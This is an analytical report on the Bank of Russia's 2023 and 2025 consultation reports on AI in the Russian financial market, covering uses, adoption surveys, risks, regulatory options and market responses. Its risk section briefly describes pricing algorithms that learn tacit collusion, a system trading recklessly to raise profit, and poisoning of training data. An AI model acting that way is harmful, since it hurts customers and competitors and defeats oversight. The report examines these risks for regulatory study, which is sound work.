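# The Bank of Russia's 2023 Consultation Report on AI in the Financial Market

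## The 2023 report and its survey of AI uses and risks

The Bank of Russia is Russia's central bank, and it also regulates and supervises most of the country's financial market, not just banks. In July 2025 it sent financial firms a letter on AI ethics, *Информационное письмо Банка России о Кодексе этики*, which drew on its monitoring of banks, non-bank financial companies, providers of professional services to the market and participants in the national payment system.

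On 3 November 2023 the Bank of Russia published a consultation report, *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* ("Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Market"). Regulators use these non-binding reports to set out their thinking and collect responses before deciding on rules. Two of the Bank's departments wrote it, one responsible for financial technology and the other for the strategic development of the market. They asked readers 25 questions, ranging from whether firms tell customers that they are dealing with AI to where existing law fails to cover its risks, and requested replies by 15 December. They did not discuss the Bank's own use of AI.

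Two months earlier Olga Skorobogatova, the Bank's first deputy governor, had explained the consultation's purpose at a conference on the Bank's ten years as "mega-regulator". Firms would tell the Bank what they wanted AI for and where they saw risks, and then "we will see whether we should regulate or not", she said, as quoted in Interfax's *Russian Central Bank plans to publish advisory report on AI* (2023). By November the Bank's provisional answer was that it saw no need to draft special rules promptly, according to its press release, *Artificial intelligence in financial market* (2023).

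The Bank took its definition of AI from Presidential Decree 490 of October 2019, which approved Russia's national AI strategy. The decree defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, achieve results comparable with those of human intellectual work. The set includes software, the computing and communications infrastructure it runs on, and the processes for handling data and searching for solutions. The Bank makes this very broad definition more precise by naming learning as the key difference from ordinary software. An AI system extracts patterns from data and adjusts its own internal parameters, whereas a programmer specifies the steps of an ordinary program. Most of the report concerns what the Bank calls traditional AI, which forecasts and classifies. Generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video on request,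 was spreading fast in 2023, and the report lists its risks separately.

Because the consultation was partly about whether to write rules, the Bank also distinguished three kinds of rule. Hard law consists of legally binding norms made by legislators or regulators, such as Russia's ban on discriminatory factors in the pricing of compulsory motor insurance. Soft law is non-binding guidance that a regulator issues or encourages, such as recommendatory letters and standards. Self-regulation consists of standards and codes that firms write for themselves without the regulator's direct involvement, such as a code of conduct that banks agree among themselves. The Bank leaned towards the less binding kinds for AI.

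### What financial firms use AI for

Credit scoring, the use of data to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, is one of the oldest uses of AI in finance. In 1991 the British retailer Marks & Spencer introduced a program that automatically handled about 90% of credit applications and similar operations, using the customer's address, credit history and account activity. Current scoring models do much the same with more data. Developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer (supervised learning), and the model learns how that answer relates to the borrower's characteristics, including bank transactions, credit history, tax returns, age, education and place of work. The model can then produce a forecast for a new customer within moments.

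The use of "alternative" data, such as spending habits, location or social-media activity, is contested. Such data can help people with thin credit histories, because a lender can consider, for example, their record of paying utility bills. The Bank of Russia reproduces a global survey from January 2020 in which 55% of respondent organisations used social-media data for scoring, 47% used geolocation and 22% used weather data. The Bank notes that customers and regulators worry about confidentiality, and that some countries restrict such data for fear of unintended discrimination. That fear is reasonable, because a model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity can still use location data that correlates with it.

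Fraud detection usually works without labelled data. The system learns what a customer's normal transactions look like, flags departures from the pattern in real time, and then blocks the payment or asks an employee to check documents and images. Fraud is rare and not directly observed, so the system can only look for unusual behaviour. Honest customers also change their behaviour abruptly, which can break the relations the algorithm relies on. Many firms therefore keep their older rule-based checks, alone or alongside the AI.

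In trading, models forecast prices and trends, mostly from past market data, and estimate transaction costs. They either warn a human trader or place orders automatically under preset conditions. Asset managers also use AI to extract figures from company reports and to rebalance portfolios. One technique, the evolutionary algorithm, accounts for possible errors in the model of each asset. Portfolios built this way show a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) about 10% better than portfolios that ignore such errors. However, the Bank found no mention in open sources of trading robots proving effective over long investment horizons. Models can be wrong about unexpected shocks, and price histories from shock periods are hard to use for training. Firms prefer to run AI alongside classical methods and compare the results.

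Robo-advisers are programs that recommend investments to suit a client's goals and tolerance for risk. Most follow simple fixed rules, and only some have begun to use predictive models. Operators can set a robo-adviser to switch to manual control when markets turn volatile or a transaction is large. Programs that also execute trades may trade too often and run up commissions. Robo-advisers also generally ignore taxes and inflation.

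Insurers can use AI to sort incoming claims, read medical records, recognise a vehicle and its damage from images, and calculate compensation. The Bank expected automatic decisions only in simple cases. It was more interested in how AI elsewhere in the economy might affect insurance. Driverless cars should crash less often, but a system fault or a hack could cause many accidents at once, and insurers would then face rare, very large losses instead of frequent small ones.

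### How many firms use it

The Bank's evidence on AI adoption in Russia was weak. It relied on a survey by the FinTech Association, an industry body, in which 95% of the financial and technology organisations that responded had AI-based systems in their business processes. The Bank gives no sample size next to the figure. Some pages later it cites the same study for "more than 95%" of participating Russian financial companies, without mentioning technology firms. On one page of charts in the study (Ассоциация ФинТех, 2023), every percentage is one that nineteen respondents would produce (5, 11, 16, 21, 26 and so on). This suggests that at least some of the results rest on very few firms, though it is only an inference from rounding, and other figures in the study do not fit a sample of nineteen.

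Two years later the Bank ran its own survey and got a very different figure, with 21% of respondents using AI regularly. The Bank of Russia's *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), a second consultation report under the same main title, gives the results for 252 organisations questioned in July 2025. They included 103 banks, 42 brokers, 30 microfinance companies and 20 insurers, with some firms active in several lines of business. The Bank chose firms that lead their segments by assets or services, or whose answers would give a reliable picture of the segment. The banks in the sample hold 90% of banking assets and the insurers 80% of insurance assets.

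The fall in reported AI use between 2023 and 2025 surely reflects differences between the surveys rather than Russian financial firms abandoning AI. The 2023 survey counted any AI system in any process, a lower bar than the regular use counted in 2025, which explains part of the gap. But adding the 15% of firms that were running pilots only raises the 2025 figure to 36%, so most of the gap must come from which firms answered. Even the 2025 sample tilts towards leading firms, so the share among all licensed firms is probably lower.

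The Bank's own summaries of the survey also give different totals, because its press release left out organisations with pilots. The press release (Bank of Russia, 2025) reported that one in five organisations already used AI and another third planned to within three years, about half in total. The full report puts the share using AI or planning to at two thirds (65%), made up of 21% regular users, 15% with pilots and 29% with plans. The remaining 35% had no plans.

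The figures by segment, in percent, are these:

| Segment | Regular use | Pilots | Plans within 1–3 years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Payment system operators | 33 | 11 | 17 | 39 |
| Securities firms | 29 | 24 | 21 | 26 |
| Investment, information and financial platforms | 29 | 5 | 32 | 34 |
| Banks | 24 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| Market infrastructure | 24 | 14 | 27 | 35 |
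| Microfinance companies | 17 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Private pension funds | 17 | 8 | 58 | 17 |
| All 252 organisations | 21 | 15 | 29 | 35 |

A firm with several lines of business counts in several rows, which is probably why the total is lower than most of them. Some rows also cover very few firms. The 17% for pension funds, for example, is two funds out of twelve. The Bank of Russia cautions that the insurers' lead over the banks partly reflects the sampling, because the two samples cover different shares of their sectors.

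AI use depends more on an institution's size than on its market segment. Interfax's *Artificial intelligence becoming widespread at biggest Russian banks* (2025) names the twelve lenders that the Bank of Russia classes as systemically important, including Sberbank, VTB and T-Bank. Eleven of the twelve used traditional AI in credit scoring and risk management. They told the Bank of Russia that the scoring of individuals and of small and medium-sized businesses was close to fully automatic. People develop the model, validate it and decide to launch it, and the model then handles the loans. Complex products and large applications still require a human decision. But over 90% of all respondents had no process in which AI worked with that much autonomy. The 95% figure from 2023 is believable for the largest institutions but misleading for the rest of the market.

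The uses of AI varied by type of firm. Among insurers already using or testing it, 67% applied it to claims and 87% to underwriting. Among brokers already using or testing it, none used it to execute trades, though 65% planned to.

### The risks, and how they would arise

The Bank of Russia argued in 2023 that AI mostly worsens risks that already exist in finance. Its list of risks is best read as a description of how harm could occur, because it includes no probabilities or loss estimates. The bank asked respondents which risks were most important and how to measure them.

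Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong, misused or misinterpreted. The code may contain errors, or a firm may use a model for a task it wasn't trained to do. A harder problem is that an accurate model can become inaccurate when the data it processes no longer resemble its training data. Generative models also hallucinate, meaning that they present false output as fact, for reasons that researchers did not fully understand in 2023. They can also get worse at particular tasks over time. Training a model on synthetic data, which are artificial records generated by another model, may pass on gaps in that other model's knowledge.

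Firms that buy AI from outside suppliers face further problems: confidential data leave the firm, the results are harder to interpret, and many firms may come to depend on a few vendors. Training sets can hold personal data and banking, tax or insurance secrets, and an attacker who steals one may be able to reconstruct part or all of the algorithm. Attackers can also poison the data by altering training records so that the model performs worse. The model processes altered records in the same way as real ones, so the firm may see quality fall and have no clear way to establish the cause.

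The Bank's main concerns for customers are discrimination and mis-selling. AI lets a firm set prices by estimating what each person is willing to pay, and a pricing system may take in factors such as religion or ethnicity. A firm can also design a system, openly or not, to optimise for the firm's own interests. A robo-adviser may then push the company's own products or rebalance a portfolio more often than the client needs, and a chatbot may steer a customer who does not realise it is a machine.

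The Bank illustrates bias with a recruiting program at Amazon. By its account, the program learned from ten years of hiring records in a male-dominated industry and marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned women's clubs or women's colleges. The example shows how a model can absorb past patterns, but it applies to lending less neatly than the Bank implies. A model trained on hiring records copies recruiters' choices, whereas a credit model can train on whether borrowers actually repaid. Bias can still enter through the lender's past decisions about whom to accept, since the lender sees repayment only from those people.

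The Bank describes how algorithms could help firms collude. Where rivals' prices are visible, a firm can use its own pricing to signal an invitation to fix prices, and algorithms can detect the signal, respond by preset rules and track who has accepted. Once a cartel exists, software can run it, adjusting prices faster, reducing misunderstandings, and detecting and even punishing members who cheat. A learning system might also arrive at tacit collusion without an agreement or any programming to collude, by finding that it earns more when it does not undercut rivals. This last form is the hardest to address under competition law, which usually depends on finding an agreement. The Bank gives no example of any of these practices from a financial market.

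The report's example of collusion is Google Shopping, which is a poor fit because Google acted alone. In June 2017 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in online search in 13 countries of the European Economic Area. Google had displayed its own comparison-shopping service prominently while its algorithms demoted rivals. The EU's General Court upheld the €2.42 billion fine in November 2021. The case fits better under market dominance, the next item on the Bank's list, although even there Google's power came from search. The Bank adds that the algorithm had learned from distorted traffic data. This makes the case sound like a training error, although by the Bank's own account the offence was that Google favoured its own service.

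The argument about dominance does not depend on Google. AI requires heavy, long-term investment, and large firms also have more data and customers who find it hard to switch. The FinTech Association estimated that small and medium-sized Russian financial companies invested on average 500 times less in AI than large ones. A gap of that size can become a barrier to entry.

Finally, the Bank judged in 2023 that the scale and character of AI use did not make it a source of systemic risk. The low adoption figures from 2025 are weak support for that judgment because they count firms, while systemic risk depends on how much of the market runs on similar systems. Nearly all of the biggest banks now score borrowers with AI. The Bank also saw how the risk could grow. If lenders rely on similar models from a few developers, they will misjudge the same borrowers at the same time. A supplier that serves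 much of the market becomes a single point of failure. Models that do well in calm conditions lose accuracy in a crisis, when people behave differently, and automation speeds up the reaction, so many firms may sell into a falling market together.

The Bank uses the 2010 Flash Crash as its example of algorithms amplifying a shock. In its account, automated trading systems placed and immediately cancelled thousands of large orders for contracts on the S&P 500 index on 6 May 2010, a deceptive tactic known as spoofing. Other traders and algorithms reacted to the false prices, the indices fell, trading halted and the market's value moved by a trillion dollars. The example shows fast automated systems reacting to one another, but it doesn't support the Bank's claim that AI models are especially sensitive to shocks. Spoofing is deliberate manipulation, nothing in the Bank's account involves a model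 that learns, and the journal article it cites alongside is about high-frequency trading.

Generative AI could add to instability in other ways. Its deep neural networks are harder to explain than older models. If many firms base decisions on AI-written market reviews, and the models were trained mostly on data from good years, the firms may all make the same mistake in a crisis, which the Bank calls herd behaviour. A badly trained system might try to increase profit by making trades with high credit or market risk. False content could also set off a run on a bank, even if the bank itself uses no AI.

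### What had changed by 2025

In its second report, the Bank of Russia stated that the set of AI risks had not changed in recent years and that its 2023 descriptions still held. Regulators abroad were still studying the threat to financial stability and still thought it unlikely. Hallucinations had become a higher priority as firms adopted generative models, and the Bank had added fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio or video, to its table of risks.

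Dependence on suppliers had become clearer. Many respondents relied on outside developers, and 37% used only third-party models. More than half chose foreign large language models, mostly open ones that a firm can run on its own machines. Running a model in-house reduces the risk of confidential data leaving the firm, but not the risk of many firms using the same model and making the same errors.

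The main novelty was AI agents, which are systems built around a large language model that plan and carry out tasks without constant human supervision. Several agents can work together. In one example, one agent examines a suspicious payment, another reviews the customer's profile and history, and a third writes up the findings for an employee. The Bank expected this autonomy to intensify the existing risks. It also asked who is responsible for the loss when an agent fails to do a task a customer gave it, a legal question that its 2023 report had not posed in this form. Agents also create data protection problems and can be used in cyberattacks. The Bank cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents actually did.

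Russian firms were cautious with AI agents. Among those using or testing AI, 21% had tried agents in IT work, including software development, and 16% in chatbots and voice assistants. Three of the systemically important banks used agents to advise customers and process documents. A fourth was using them to develop and validate other AI models.

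## The regulatory options and why the Bank preferred soft law

Before setting out its own approach, the Bank of Russia compared how other jurisdictions regulate AI. It sorted them into three models:

| Model | How the Bank defined it | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Binding rules on developing, deploying and operating AI, with bans on some systems and extra requirements for riskier ones | European Union, Brazil |
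| Hybrid | A risk-based mix of hard law, soft law and self-regulation | China, Canada, United States |
| Stimulating | Soft law and self-regulation, with no restrictive measures on AI at all | United Kingdom, Singapore |

The Bank presented this as a rough division, and several of its examples fit badly. The EU's draft AI Act was restrictive in that it would have banned social scoring and real-time biometric identification in public places, but it left minimal-risk AI to voluntary codes of ethics. The EU was therefore combining hard and soft law according to risk, which is how the Bank defined the hybrid model. Some supervisors in the EU held views very close to the Bank's. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, wanted oversight of algorithms to be proportionate, risk-based and technology-neutral. It favoured advance checks only in exceptional cases, such as algorithms that firms use to meet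 capital requirements.

China, in the hybrid group, already had binding AI rules while the EU was still negotiating its own. From March 2022, Chinese law barred firms from using algorithms that analyse customers' habits and transactions to offer them unjustifiably different services. From January 2023, firms had to label AI-generated content, and rules on generative AI followed in August, covering training data, personal data and forbidden content. By the Bank's definitions, China looks at least as restrictive as the EU.

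Canada counted as a hybrid partly because of a bill that had not passed. In the United States, much of the AI guidance was voluntary, and the binding rules on lending came from older law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders they had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex algorithm had made the decision. This rule is technology-neutral, meaning that it applies whatever technology the lender uses.

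In March 2023, the British government proposed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, without special rules or risk levels for whole sectors. The Bank of England had asked in October 2022 whether existing financial regulation was enough for AI, and the Bank of Russia put much the same question to its own market in 2023. Singapore published principles for AI in finance in 2018, and in 2022 added a testing system that developers can use to check their own compliance with its general AI framework.

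The Bank did not place Russia in any of the three groups. Its emphasis on stimulating AI suggests that Russia belongs with Britain and Singapore, but it described its approach as a combination of soft law, self-regulation and targeted binding rules in proportion to risk, which is almost word for word its definition of "hybrid". The two descriptions are compatible if the first applies to 2023 and the second to the future. In 2023 the Bank relied on general law and voluntary guidance, as Britain did, but it kept the option of writing AI-specific rules later.

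Two of the hybrid examples have since weakened. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the Bank had cited as a significant step. Canada's bill lapsed the same month, when Parliament was prorogued. In its 2025 report, the Bank still listed the Canadian bill as under consideration.

### Three tiers of risk

The Bank wanted a risk-based approach, in which requirements become stricter as the likelihood and size of possible harm grow. It also wanted to weigh that harm against the benefits of using the technology, so a risky use could face lighter rules if the expected gains were large. The Bank of Russia divided the risks into three tiers:

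- **Risks that need no intervention.** The Bank would generally leave these to firms. It might still take an interest in AI used for internal processes if the law already regulates those processes and AI could defeat the law's purpose.
- **Risks that self-regulation and recommendations can limit.** Industry associations or the regulator publish non-binding guidance, and firms adopt ethical principles and share good practice. Russia already had two such codes, one on AI and one on data use, with 209 participating organisations between them. The Bank suggested preparing another with firms, specifically for finance. Firms could also invite the Bank to observe their AI projects, or test products with it in a regulatory "sandbox".
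- **Risks that need a regulator's attention.** Binding requirements belong here, both those already in force and any that the Bank might add. "Attention" does not automatically mean a new rule, because the Bank would first monitor the market, consult firms and assess the likely effects.

The Bank set no thresholds between the tiers and did not sort everyday products into them, so the placements in the following example are an interpretation. Suppose a bank uses AI for a coding assistant, a customer chatbot and a credit-scoring model.

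The coding assistant suggests code that the bank's programmers review before using. Most mistakes waste the bank's time but don't affect customers, so this use needs no intervention. That could change if the assistant wrote code for a process the law already regulates, such as calculating a bank's capital.

The chatbot answers questions about cards and fees. A wrong answer can cost a customer money, but usually not much, and an employee can correct it. Non-binding recommendations that firms tell customers they are talking to a machine and let them ask for a person therefore seem enough. If the same chatbot began giving clients individual investment recommendations, it would move to a different tier, because that activity has binding rules on software.

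The credit-scoring model affects who gets a loan. It can repeat one error across thousands of applicants, who cannot see how it works, so it needs a regulator's attention. This placement has the most support in the Bank's text, whose discussion of this tier cites the rules on validating banks' risk models.

Even so, the rules for a scoring model depend on who runs it. The Bank's examples of binding rules on risk models apply to banks, while a microfinance company can use a very similar model on a very similar borrower. The Bank seems to have noticed this gap, because it asked respondents whether its approach to banks' operational risk could be recommended to other financial firms where AI substantially affects customers or the firm's stability. It did not propose making that approach compulsory for them.

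### The rules already in force

The Bank could do without new rules partly because older ones already reached AI. It gave four examples:

- Regulation 730-P sets requirements for validating the models that banks use to assess risk, which means checking that they work as intended.
- Regulation 716-P requires banks to manage operational risk, including model risk.
- Directive 4980-U sets a procedure for accrediting software that gives individual investment recommendations.
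- The ban on discriminatory factors in compulsory motor insurance pricing applies whatever scoring technology an insurer uses.

The Bank has updated at least one of these, amending 716-P in October 2024 to address outsourcing risk. The software vendor Финист-Софт covers this change in its presentation *Внедрение требований Указания Банка России от 22.10.2024 № 6906-У* (2025).

An advantage of technology-neutral rules is that a bank cannot escape an accuracy standard by replacing a statistical formula with a neural network. They also avoid the need to settle whether a particular program counts as AI, which would be a frequent argument under a definition as broad as the one in Russia's AI strategy.

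These rules also have gaps. Banning a discriminatory factor does not keep correlated data out of a model. The two banking regulations cover the quality of models and the bank's own risks, but an accurate, profitable model can still treat some applicants unfairly. None of the four examples requires lenders to tell rejected borrowers why they were refused, as American law does. In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, the Bank did suggest giving more attention to firms that explain the logic of AI credit scoring to customers. But it was describing good practice that could widen access to finance, not a duty to the customer.

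### Why the Bank held back

The Bank of Russia ruled out promptly drafting separate AI rules, but only "at the moment". It might consider special requirements in particular cases after further consultation with the market, and could first try them out in pilots. These could include experimental legal regimes, which relax certain rules for a limited test.

Elvira Nabiullina, the Bank's governor, took the same position five days after the report came out. She said strong legislation was "probably possible in some areas", but only after a thorough analysis of the risks and consultation with the market. She expected the market to deal with some dangers through self-regulation and ethical norms, particularly in the early stages, according to TASS's *Strict AI regulation would be possible only after thorough risk analysis*.

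The Bank of Russia objected to AI-specific rules mainly because they would become outdated. It named three kinds: certification of algorithms, requirements for their architecture, and requirements for the size of training samples. It argued that such rules are less adaptable than general ones and that regulators might not revise them as fast as the technology changes.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator requires a scoring model to learn from at least 100,000 past loans. The rule would block a lender that might get good results from far fewer by adapting an existing model, but allow one that reaches the number with old loans that no longer represent its customers. Certification has a related weakness, since a certificate applies only to the version examined and retraining produces a new one. The Bank does not object to all advance checks on software, however, and has its own accreditation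 procedure for investment-advice programs.

The Bank also preferred soft law because AI is a general-purpose technology, and excessive rules in finance could slow its development in other industries. It was following national policy too. In 2020 Russia had adopted, with the Bank's participation, a concept for regulating AI and robotics that called for a risk-based approach, self-regulation and ethical rules.

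### The case for binding rules on credit scoring

The EU's treatment of consumer credit is the most serious challenge to this approach. The draft AI Act classed systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk because they can determine access to money or to essentials such as housing. Developers and lenders would face binding requirements on reliability, safety, the quality of training data, disclosure and risk management. Brazil's bill also classed credit scoring as high-risk, with duties to test and document systems and make them easier to explain.

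Borrowers have good reason to want a legal duty, because someone refused a loan usually cannot tell whether the model was wrong or compare the decision with those of other applicants. Competition offers little protection if lenders use similar models and data. A voluntary code will appeal most to firms that were already careful, whereas a legal duty also covers careless firms and applies before harm occurs.

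The EU adopted the Act in 2024. According to the Bank of Russia, the final version still treats credit scoring as high-risk, along with risk assessment in life and health insurance. The Bank's reply addressed the Act in general rather than its treatment of credit scoring. It warned that excessive or hasty regulation could damage the competitiveness of a market or a whole jurisdiction, and it cited repeated protests from more than 40 technology companies and industry associations about rigid and disproportionate rules. These protests are thin evidence because they rest on predictions by the firms that would bear the costs. The Bank also noted that Europeans were still debating the Act's economic effects.

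A better argument against new rules is that they would duplicate existing ones. EU banks already have to follow rules on digital resilience, and European Banking Authority guidelines call for prudent lending standards and consumer protection whatever technology a bank uses. More rules might add paperwork without making many decisions fairer.

The argument that rules age quickly is weaker against the EU's approach. Unlike a minimum sample size, requirements for good data, risk management and disclosure can still apply when model architectures change. The Act's list of high-risk uses could become outdated because it must be amended to cover new ones, but lenders are unlikely to stop assessing borrowers.

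For credit scoring, then, the EU has the stronger case in principle, but it is less clear whether its rules will work in practice. The main high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

Most other regulators had not followed the EU. In its 2025 report the Bank of Russia found that the great majority of foreign financial regulators still preferred technology-neutral rules, mostly supplemented by recommendations, and that bills in Brazil and Britain had long been pending. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025), which announced the Bank's advisory ethics code, gave these worldwide trends as one reason for choosing soft regulation. But soft law's popularity may only mean that many regulators are waiting, and it is not evidence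 that soft law protects borrowers. The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026), published in May, again promised soft regulation and a technology-neutral approach.

### The laws the Bank did support

The Bank was much more willing to change laws that made AI harder to build. In 2023 it backed work on anonymised data, outsourcing and liability.

Russian law had no procedure for private firms to anonymise personal data, that is, to process them so that nobody can identify the person without additional information. The official methods formally applied only to state and municipal bodies. Bill 992331-7 would provide a procedure for everyone else and simplify consent to data processing. The Bank of Russia expected the bill to reduce the risks of training models on anonymised data.

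The bill became Federal Law 233-FZ on 8 August 2024, as DataGuidance's *Russia* reported, but its main mechanism is a state information system. Companies that hold personal data must supply it to this system in anonymised form when the Ministry of Digital Development requests it, according to the law firm Denuo. State bodies can use the data immediately, while businesses that meet the requirements must wait a year. The duty to supply data began on 1 September 2025, according to the consultancy Acsour.

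Training AI is one of the law's stated aims, but data at least a year old are of limited use to a lender if borrowers' behaviour has since changed. Zhirnova and Soldatkina (2024), in *К вопросу о правовом режиме обезличенных персональных данных*, also judged that not all the recent changes to the law on anonymised data were successful.

Bill 404786-8 would let financial firms outsource the processing of customer data. Training large models takes hardware that many firms do not own, but bank secrecy prevented them from sending this data to a cloud provider. Вести.ru's *Банкам разрешили передавать данные клиентов IT-компаниям* reports that the bill passed its first reading in November 2023, the month the Bank published its report. The second reading came almost three years later.

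Security was one source of disagreement. In April 2026 the FSB, Russia's security service, wanted tighter requirements for contractors, while the financial intelligence agency Rosfinmonitoring wanted a clear definition of the data that banks could send out (www1.ru, *Banking Secrecy May Be Sent to the Clouds*, 2026, citing the newspaper *Vedomosti*). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in its second and third readings on 14 October (Парламентская газета, *Правила IT-аутсорсинга в России хотят ужесточить*, 2026). By 19 November President Putin had signed a law that matches the bill in subject and history (CNews, *Путин разрешил банкам передавать закрытую информацию на обработку ИТ-компаниям*, 2026).

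The result is detailed hard law. Kashtanov and Kapranov (2026), in *Банки смогут хранить данные клиентов на чужих серверах*, describe how it will work:

1. A financial firm chooses an accredited IT company or a state-controlled bank with a universal licence. The servers must be in Russia.
2. An organisation with a licence from the FSB or from FSTEC, the state agency for technical data protection, audits the contractor.
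3. The firm notifies the Bank of Russia and attaches the audit's findings.
4. It waits 60 days, and may then transfer the data unless the Bank forbids it.

Contractors must also undergo an annual audit and report cybersecurity incidents within two hours. Customers do not need to give additional consent. The law takes effect a year after its official publication, so firms cannot use it before late 2027.

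It should help smaller firms most, because running their own infrastructure costs them more relative to its size. But it adds no computing capacity. Anton Salov, who heads an association of cloud providers, told Kashtanov and Kapranov that demand from finance could further strain Russia's commercial data centres. It could also deepen the dependence on a few suppliers that the Bank had listed among the risks of AI.

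Rules on liability have progressed least. The Bank wanted an approach to dividing responsibility for harm between the developer of an AI system and the organisation that uses it. For example, if a lender buys a scoring model with a hidden fault and wrongly rejects thousands of people, the law would have to settle how to divide the loss between the lender and the supplier. In 2023 the Bank named no bill on this and said only that it intended to take part in the work. Two years later it was still raising the question, now for AI agents.

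## What banks, insurers and others answered

On 22 May 2024 the Bank of Russia announced that market participants supported its assessment of AI in finance and its principles for regulating it. The outcome report shows broad support but also a good deal of disagreement, which the announcement left out.

The Bank of Russia received 33 written responses. Banks sent 15 and insurers sent 6, so nearly two thirds came from financial firms that the Bank supervises. The other 12 came from industry associations, universities, infrastructure organisations and leading AI developers. The Bank did not name the respondents, and its categories did not include consumer organisations, microfinance companies, brokers or pension funds. Any views from the last three groups probably came through an association.

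The Association of Banks of Russia probably responded. It wrote in its annual report for 2023 that it had submitted a position, but did not describe it. It also wrote that its proposals had been taken into account in bill 404786-8, on outsourcing the processing of customer data. The Bank of Russia was asking for views on this bill, so some of the support may have come from organisations that had helped shape the plans.

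The Bank also discussed the 2023 report at round tables and at FINOPOLIS, a financial technology forum held that November. The large banks were prominent there too. Governor Nabiullina moderated the main debate on AI, where the heads of Sberbank, VTB and Alfa-Bank spoke alongside the mayor of Moscow and the digital development minister, according to FINOPOLIS's *BUSINESS PROGRAMM 2023* (2023). A separate session was about whether consumers could use AI themselves, for example against fraudsters. The head of the Bank's consumer protection service moderated its panel of three bankers and an academic.

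VTB's head, Andrei Kostin, told the forum that countries were unlikely to agree on common rules for AI, and compared the technology to nuclear energy. He also said VTB had budgeted 160 billion roubles for information technology in the following year, much of it for AI. Both remarks appear in a FinTech Association digest of press reports (AFT, 2023).

### How many organisations the percentages represent

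The Bank reported most results as percentages, without saying how many organisations answered each question. The 33 respondents cannot all have answered every question, because no whole number out of 33 rounds to 96%, 89%, 80% or 54%. The last column of this table gives the largest number of respondents who could have withheld support, assuming ordinary rounding and one answer per response.

| Proposition | Support | Most who can have withheld it |
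|---|---|---|
| The Bank's regulatory approach is right | 100% | 0 |
| Ethical principles and voluntary standards are necessary for some AI risks | 96% | 1 |
| AI will have a favourable effect on prices for consumers | 91% | 3 |
| An ethics code for AI in finance is worth exploring | 89% | 3 |
| The Bank could recommend banks' operational-risk methods to other financial firms | 80% | 6 |
| Firms should form consortia to develop AI together | 80% | 6 |
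| The respondent's strategy documents cover AI, or soon will | 79% | 7 |
| A firm should have a central body to control its use of AI | 54% | 13 |

At 96%, only one organisation can have disagreed or been undecided. The 54% is a majority of one or two, for example 15 against 13. With so few respondents, a few more from a different part of the market could have changed some of the results. The Bank did not break the answers down by type of respondent, so insurers might have disagreed with banks on any of the less popular proposals without the published results showing it.

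The wording of the questions also limits what the results show. The Bank of Russia asked whether principles, guidance and voluntary standards were a necessary part of regulating "some" AI risks. Someone who wanted a binding law on credit scoring could also say yes, since even the EU's AI Act allows voluntary codes. None of the 25 questions asked respondents to choose between voluntary and binding rules for a particular use of AI.

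Respondents unanimously supported the regulatory approach, but banks had little apparent reason to object. The Bank of Russia was not proposing to impose new duties on financial firms soon, and its summary combined the approach with a list of measures that would help them, such as easier use of anonymised data and outside computing infrastructure. The unanimous support is decent evidence that the organisations that replied found the approach acceptable, but little evidence of whether it would protect their customers.

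### Where respondents disagreed about regulation

Supporters of a sector code expected it to increase the trust of clients and investors and to help the regulator observe risks. Some thought it would work better if firms required senior managers and AI developers to read it, and took it into account when analysing model risk. Opponents said that Russia's existing AI ethics codes were sufficient and applied to any industry, including finance, and that provisions on finance could be added to them if necessary. The Bank of Russia later wrote in its conclusions that respondents had "supported the creation" of a code, although the 89% who agreed had been asked only whether the idea was worth exploring.

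The proposal on operational risk (the risk of loss from failed processes, systems or people) would have affected non-banks most, because banks already had to follow these methods. Some respondents wanted more discussion, arguing that ordinary procedures for managing model risk would often be enough and that non-banks work differently. Banks were the largest group of respondents, so much of the 80% support may have come from firms recommending rules that already applied to them.

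Respondents were most divided over whether each firm should have a central body to control how it adopts and uses AI. Critics argued that each firm should decide for itself, depending on how digitalised it is and how it is organised. They said that requiring a new compliance unit would add needless costs and administrative work. Others thought that general risk management was sufficient at the current level of AI use. That argument is convincing for a small insurer with one purchased chatbot, but less so for a large bank where separate departments run dozens of models and nobody is responsible for all of them.

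Respondents also warned in general terms that excessive regulation could slow the adoption of AI. At a banking congress in May 2026, the heads of two of the banks at FINOPOLIS put this more strongly. Kostin called for "maximally liberal legislation", and Alfa-Bank's Vladimir Verkhoshinsky said there was no need to regulate AI at this stage and that doing so was impossible, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). Nabiullina told the same congress that overregulation was the main risk. These remarks don't show what either bank wrote in 2023, if it wrote anything, but they make it unlikely that the largest banks were pressing for stricter rules.

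### Autonomy, prices and the next few years

The Bank of Russia asked firms to rate AI's role in their internal processes from 0 (not used) to 10 (used autonomously). The processes included risk management, fraud prevention, software development and dealing with customers. The average rating was 6, and the Bank concluded that firms were cautious and preferred controlled use over autonomous use.

This score is difficult to interpret. The Bank of Russia published one average for all processes, so a 6 could mean moderate use everywhere or near-autonomous fraud detection alongside very little AI in customer service. The scale also combines how much a firm uses AI with how independently the AI works, so it is unclear how to score a bank that uses AI for every loan but has an employee approve each decision.

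The 91% who expected a favourable effect on consumer prices argued that AI cuts operating costs, improves analysis and risk management, and makes sales more effective. Sceptics said that nobody had yet proved the economic benefit of large-scale AI use, and that prices would also depend on competition and regulation. Another group expected customers to benefit only in the long run, because in the medium term firms would use the savings to recover what they had spent on AI systems, infrastructure and staff training.

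The sceptics have the better argument, because lower costs lead to lower prices only if competitors force firms to pass them on, and respondents ranked abuse of market dominance among the most serious risks of AI. Respondents also expected more flexible, individual pricing within three to five years. That could make a loan or insurance policy cheaper for some customers and more expensive for others, so even a fall in the average price would not help everyone.

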